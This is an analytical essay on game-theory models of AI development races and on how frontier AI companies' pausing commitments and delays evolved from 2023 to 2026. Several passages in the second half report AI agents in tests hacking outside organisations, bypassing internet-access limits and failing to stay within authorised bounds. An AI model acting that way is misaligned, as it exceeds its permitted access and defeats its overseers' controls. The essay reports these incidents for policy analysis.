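*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines what difference it makes that governments can change their policies from year to year. It concerns AGI rather than superintelligence. In its model, two countries are trying to develop AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half.

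A country that hurries while its rival goes at the normal pace raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so both countries will hurry if c is 1 but could agree not to if c is 3.

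Countries can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Each can promise to go at the normal pace as long as the other does, and to hurry from then on if the other ever hurries. This doesn't work if both know which round will be the last, because neither can be punished for hurrying in that round. Both will hurry then whatever happened earlier, so neither has anything to lose by hurrying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

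The game ends when AGI arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. If c is 1 in the same example, and we ignore any income that the countries earn from ordinary AI in the meantime, a country that cheats gains its advantage of 1.6 only if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival can respond. The race it sets off leaves it 1 worse off whenever AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, the advantage is worth 0.16 on average, so cheating isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile only above 62.5%. So the threat of retaliation works best while AGI is some way off. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance constant. If both countries could see it rising towards 62.5%, their cooperation might break down early, as it does when they know which round is last.

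The threat of punishment also works only if each country can tell when the other starts to hurry, so Abraham and colleagues think that verification matters even more in a repeated game.

### Racing to the precipice

In both of these models, the modeller chooses the level of danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can determine how much danger people accept. In its model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

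A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and its AI would work with probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth s − D. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e, which makes staying behind worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore overtake if

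s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can afford safety of at most D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. Any more caution than this would provoke the second team into taking even greater risks to win.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The second team would get 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by staying behind and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by speeding up. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can maintain safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At that level of enmity, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

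They also work out the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
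| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the outcome safer or leaves it unchanged. A higher μ has the same effect, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains relatively little by cutting its precautions. If μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that learns it is just behind or just ahead of a rival has a strong reason to take a little more risk. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know, but by their own formulas, two teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

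More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. In general, though, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between those that remain.

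These percentages aren't forecasts. Nobody can measure enmity or put capability and safety on the same scale, and real developers don't jump straight to an equilibrium. The model also assumes that a team can remove all the danger by taking full precautions. This assumption matters a great deal for superintelligence, because if nobody knows how to control one, even a team with no rivals would face a risk that precautions could not fully remove.

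The other assumption is that a disaster is no worse than losing to the most hated rival, since both are worth 0 to a team. If a disaster is instead worth −C, the same derivation gives the leader a safety level of D(1 + C)/e. With a lead (D) of 0.1 and enmity (e) of 0.5, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if C is 1, and to complete safety if C is 4. So the race to the bottom in the original model is severe partly because teams treat killing everyone as not much worse than coming second.

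### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also proceed too soon without any rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects the rest, and each will take it if they estimate its value to be positive. Their estimates are right on average, but the person who acts will be the most optimistic, who is more likely than the rest to have overestimated the step's value.

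Suppose superintelligence isn't safe to build, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With 20 developers, it would be 88%. For N developers, each with a chance p of error, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

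Real developers probably don't make independent errors, because they read the same research and test similar systems. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 10%. But people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build are less likely to found a company to build it, so those in a position to decide may be unusually optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues note this problem when they discuss who should vote on such decisions.

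Voting is one of their remedies. If the five developers agreed to go ahead only when at least three judged it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41% to under 1%. The developers could also share their evidence, or each demand a wider margin of safety before acting. Bostrom and colleagues sum up these remedies in a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so. They also raise the possibility that everyone affected should vote, which would come closer to the consent that premise (2) requires.

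The curse can work against restraint too. If a treaty needed all five developers to sign, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, a good treaty would fail 41% of the time. A treaty that took effect once most developers had signed would avoid this, but it would leave any that hadn't signed free to build.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, argues that history doesn't clearly support Bostrom and colleagues' principle, which they concede. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had waited for his colleagues to agree. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have been much too deferential, and that a tendency to act alone could have done good by correcting this. For superintelligence, the reply to Thierer's case for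 permissionless innovation applies here too, since society has to survive the people who act alone and are wrong.

### Whether self-interest could favour a moratorium

A government might accept all of this and still believe that its own interests require it to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that belief with a model of two states. The paper is a preprint dated May 8 that had not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

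Each state either pauses, which the authors treat as completely safe, or races, with a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. They chose 15% on the basis of surveys of AI researchers. Four variables then determine what each state should do:

- Δ is the capability gap between the leading state and the other.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
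- C is the cost of losing control, compared with a gain of 1 from winning safely.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing to a rival that keeps control, and −C if the winner loses control. If sᵢ is its own level of safety and sⱼ its rival's, either 1 or 0.85, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(lose) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

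If two equally capable states both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%, and its expected payoff is about 0.695 − 0.123C. Racing against a paused rival is therefore worse than pausing if C is above about 1.6, meaning that the drop in value from defeat to catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat.

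If C is higher than 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races, because by racing it would add more to the danger than it could hope to gain. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they have an assurance game. Below 1.6 both will race. The thresholds for equal states change with the other variables as follows:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause regardless if C is above |
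|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Restraint is easier when the loser can still expect a tolerable future, and when neither state can be sure that a sprint would win.

When one state is ahead, it may do better by pausing while the other does better by racing. Suppose C is 2, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader then has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. It does better by pausing even if the other state races, since its expected payoff is 0.51 instead of 0.45. But the other state can raise its own chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, so it does. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Pausing first would not persuade the other state to pause, so the leader would have to make racing worse for that state, or losing less bad.

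The model's main weakness as a case for a moratorium is that it treats a pause as careful development of superintelligence. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to win the contest safely. In an actual moratorium nobody would win, and a state that broke it would have no competitor. If each state valued a lasting halt at 0.5 and a lone racer were certain to be first, racing would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and a state would prefer to keep the moratorium only if C were above 2.3. If states valued the halt at less than 0.5, the threshold would be higher.

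Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is good evidence of greater concern, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as losing. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium still appears limited. They also note that a party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest.

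### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They grant two assumptions to those who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

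War is one danger of a race to build superintelligence. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, the Chinese government would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. It might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. China might hold back if it could steal the research and keep up, but the United States would then lose the lead it was racing for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on this argument, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

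The next danger is that a government loses control of the system, and one that could defeat every army would be about the worst to lose control of. It would also probably have to improve very quickly, because otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene, and rapid improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control.

Finally, the few people who controlled such a system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country. This would make a coup much easier, so even if the United States won the race, it might lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

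The argument about war is the strongest of the three, because it follows directly from what supporters of racing already believe. The danger to democracy is real for citizens, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be in control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They think any "non-negligible" chance of these disasters would make both countries prefer mutual restraint to building alone, but this doesn't follow. A 5% risk is not negligible, but with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, it still leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion holds only if the dangers together outweigh the gain. The risk of war could make up the difference in that example if building alone brought a 10% chance of a war in which the builder lost more than 50.

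They acknowledge that mistrust can make racing rational. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about national survival will then build. The solution is to reduce the 20%, which is why they put so much weight on verification.

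Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would defeat any treaty covering AI in general, since armies and businesses use much the same systems. They expect a project to build superintelligence to be easier to pick out, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They admit this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or train with much less computing power.

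### What the rivals believe and what they can see

These models use each country's own estimates of the prize, the size of the disaster and its probability, and rivals may disagree about them. Suppose that country A puts the risk of losing control at 20% and country B puts it at 5%, with the same gains and losses as before. B will build regardless of what A does. A would pause if B did, but it knows that B will build, so it builds too. Better verification wouldn't help, because A is already right about what B will do. For both to pause, either someone has to persuade B that the risk is higher, which would mean misleading B if its estimate is correct, or A has to change what B stands to gain.

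This makes research into the risk valuable for diplomacy as well as for engineering. Abraham and colleagues think the United States and China could align their incentives if both came to believe that the risks of hurrying exceed the benefits of being first. In another RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that existential risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

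Research that reveals how close each country is to superintelligence might make countries less cautious. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities, while an assurance game requires each side to know that the other has paused. Both conditions can be met, because a country can learn whether its rival is keeping an agreement without learning how close the rival is to superintelligence. Inspectors could confirm that nobody is training a forbidden system and keep everything else they see confidential.

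## What competition did to caution, 2023 to 2026

If these models are right, AI companies will take fewer precautions when rivals are close behind, and will be most willing to stop when they expect others to stop too. The companies' conduct since 2023 is only a rough test of this, because nobody can observe how careful they would have been without rivals, and most of what outsiders know comes from what the companies chose to publish.

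### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". It called for a six-month pause that would be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, it called for governments to impose one.

No leading developer announced a pause after the March 2023 open letter called for one, and no government ordered one. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

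Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. A developer who agreed with him would have carried on even without rivals, so carrying on doesn't show that competition defeated caution. Musk is a better example, because he publicly endorsed a pause and then started a competing AI company.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules. PC Gamer's article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic said the rules implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever it could no longer keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

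By May 2025 the promise was more specific. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered the case where a model needed stricter protections, called ASL-3, that the company could not yet provide. Anthropic would not train another model that was equally or more capable. If a model in training reached that level, the company would "pause training" until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that the standard was sufficient.

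Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and has no general promise to pause. In an appendix, the company commits to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

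- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

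Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless a careless rival gave it an excuse not to. The new one lets it continue unless it has evidence that it is well ahead or that all its close rivals are careful. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

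Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise is a version of the replaceability argument. The company says the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, so it was responding to a race it expected to face.

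Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026). Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had done little and now cared more about competitiveness. One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, since RAND researchers had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". A company without competitors would have had some of these problems too, but Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

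GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the change did not weaken any protection already in place. The announcement also contains some evidence for the race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. Competition seems to have been compatible with affordable precautions, but Anthropic gave up its promise to take expensive ones later.

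People still disagree about how firm the promise had been. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reports hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. If the developers are in an assurance game, withdrawing a promise to pause makes a halt harder, because it gives rivals a reason to trust later promises less.

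### The employees' letter and the summer pauses

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them signed. They wrote that AI capability might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

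The signatories work for several competing companies, so their agreement is strong evidence that people inside the industry feel the pressure. But the claim that nobody can slow down alone also excuses the people who make it. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who are among the people best placed to slow their own companies.

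Signing also required little of them, since they asked for a way to slow down later without promising to do so now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

OpenAI did slow down that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks for training aimed at deployment, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

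Anthropic had found a similar problem. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, it announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

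These pauses show that companies can stop some of their work while rivals continue. But both companies had just had an accident, and a company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop as well as ethical ones. The pauses are better evidence that companies respond to accidents than that they will hold back to prevent one.

### The call to slow down, and the answers

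Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but the other two steps depended on rivals and governments.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

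President Trump refused. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Homeland Security Newswire attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

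The New Indian Express connects these remarks with a model by Roussel and colleagues in which two states can race or pause. In that model, agreement is hardest when the winner's advantage is at its maximum, which is what a government assumes if it believes the winner takes everything.

China's answer was also hostile. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had given China grounds for suspicion, because he wanted it to cooperate on safety while the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. The *New Indian Express* notes that under this plan the United States would slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

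After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and the heads of six technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and does not commit any company to slow down.

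OpenAI halted work on its models twice more that month. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

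On September 28 news broke that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). KTVU says OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. Shelving the model seems a more impressive act of restraint than pausing after an attack, because the company gave up a planned product in response to its own tests.

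### Releases, a stock-market listing and a delay

Companies kept releasing other products. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

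These releases did not break any promise. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and companies had probably trained most of these models before he called for it. But the releases showed no sign that the industry's leaders had just agreed to slow down.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It warned investors in a prospectus filed on October 26 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

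In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the business plan to mean that Anthropic intends to have AI build better AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so, and will not adopt most of the pacing plan unless the rest of the industry does too. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company has to keep growing quickly to pay bills of that size, even if its managers are patient.

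Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after a record sale that raised $81 billion. In theory, public shareholders could push the company to hurry. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks who would keep the authority to stop work on the next model after the listing. Mowshowitz answers that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust meant to protect its mission. The founders could therefore order a pause that shareholders disliked, but outsiders would have little power to force one.

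On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of employees to safety and security work, was moving over 100 others, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

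Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would make it the clearest case so far of a company slowing down as a precaution. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic's October prospectus, which had already disclosed the delay, also revealed that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). These accidents may not have caused the delay, but they gave managers who knew about them more reason to want one.

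### How much the companies held back

The table compares these acts of restraint with two others. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later estimated that the delay lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

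| Act of restraint in 2026 | How long | Cost | What it left out | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About four months | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate | Everything except release | Anyone could see the release in June, but not whether the model was ready in February |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning in August | Two weeks, and until August 28 for its largest run | Unknown | Other training | Mainly OpenAI |
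| Anthropic pauses riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unknown | Other training | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | Until it trusted its new safeguards | "A real competitive cost", according to OpenAI | Less capable models | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Sales of the new model | Models already on sale | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but not the test results |
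| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Work on existing models | Anthropic, and its evaluators if they have enough access |
| Anthropic holds back new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Sales of new models | Models already released | Anyone could see the lack of releases, but not the reason |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks for each new frontier model | Slower research | Safety and security work | Anthropic, and its evaluators if they have enough access |

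Outsiders can check whether a company has released a model much more easily than whether it has trained one. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. Evaluators inside the companies could check training too, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

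The six-week delay may put a company at a serious disadvantage. Amodei calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies.

The cost in money is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The true figure could be much smaller, because existing models also attract new customers, or larger if customers left for a rival and stayed. Anthropic can afford it either way, since it had $131 billion on hand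 before it sold shares to the public.

### Whether competition defeated caution

OpenAI and Anthropic have now shown that a company can slow down even if its rivals don't, which contradicts the strongest claim about competition. In February an Anthropic executive thought it pointless to make unilateral commitments while rivals raced ahead, but in November the company delayed its next model without waiting for anyone to follow. Tech Trenches, which is unsympathetic to Anthropic, notes that the company's earlier pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same.

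Competition seems to limit how long companies will hold back, without making restraint impossible. Companies have held back for weeks or a few months, usually after an accident and in ways their businesses could withstand. None has promised to stop for as long as safety requires regardless of what its rivals do, and the company that came closest withdrew its commitment.

This weakens executives' claim that rivals leave them no choice. A company that can delay by six weeks has to explain why it cannot delay by twelve. It may have a good explanation, because in a long delay it could lose the lead, staff and money that let it influence others. But that is an argument about how much restraint it can exercise without losing that influence, and it needs evidence about rivals' progress.

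### The charge of commercial motive

Some critics think the companies are using talk of danger for commercial ends. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a business risk in October, then to the public as safety leadership in November. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay.

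Others suspect that established companies want rules to keep newcomers out. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, argues that if lawmakers regulate only companies that can afford large teams of lawyers, those companies will write the rules and "close the club behind them". The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler's argument would answer Trump's question, since AI companies might want rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

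Even a sincere slowdown could suit the leading developers, because if everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

But several facts don't fit this explanation well. Anthropic announced the delay after selling its shares, so the announcement could not have raised the sale price, although it could still benefit insiders who kept their shares. Before the sale, Anthropic warned investors that delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors. OpenAI shelved a model it could have sold. Employees of several rival companies signed the July letter, though they would not all have gained from the same rules. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also rejects the charge of hypocrisy, on the grounds that Anthropic suffered real and continuing harm for one of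 its safety positions that spring.

A company may sincerely fear superintelligence and still prefer the precautions that cost it least. Its motives don't affect whether its warnings are true.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Records from inside Anthropic would help most. A dated plan from before October would show whether the company had intended to start pretraining in November. Records of its chips would show how they were used instead. If the chips were late, or if Anthropic used them to serve paying customers, it gave up less by delaying than it appears to have. Evaluators with enough access could check this and publish the answer without revealing how the model works.

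Rivals' progress will provide another test. Suppose Google releases a better model in December and Anthropic's safety work is still unfinished in January. If competition decides the matter, Anthropic will start training anyway. Amodei says the company will wait if he is not satisfied, and it will do so if it is willing to accept a real disadvantage. A company that cared mainly about appearances would announce pauses when it needed investors or new laws, and would hold back mostly where customers would not notice.

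One company's decision to wait in one month would prove little, because late chips or rivals' setbacks could also explain it. A better test would be whether the length of companies' delays depends more on the state of their safety work or on how close their rivals are. This test would require several companies to publish in advance their planned training dates and what they had to finish before starting.

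## Forms of restraint: bans, treaties, speed limits and capability caps

A company that delays its next model by six weeks can end the delay whenever it likes. People who want restraint to last longer, or to bind rivals too, have proposed laws, a treaty and common industry standards. These proposals differ in what they forbid, who checks compliance and the conditions for lifting the limit, and they depend on different premises of the argument for restraint.

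### A permanent ban

The strictest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

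The ban may cover much more AI than its name suggests. In the sponsors' summary, AI counts as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A court might apply that to models already on sale. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition, which requires AI to exceed people in most domains, but even this would cover systems only slightly better than people. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

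The summary includes no provision for ending the ban, so Congress would have to repeal it. A permanent ban needs a stronger reason than premise (3), and Sanders' reason is that a system smarter than people could act outside their control. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, says a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". This more limited claim fits the restraint argument better.

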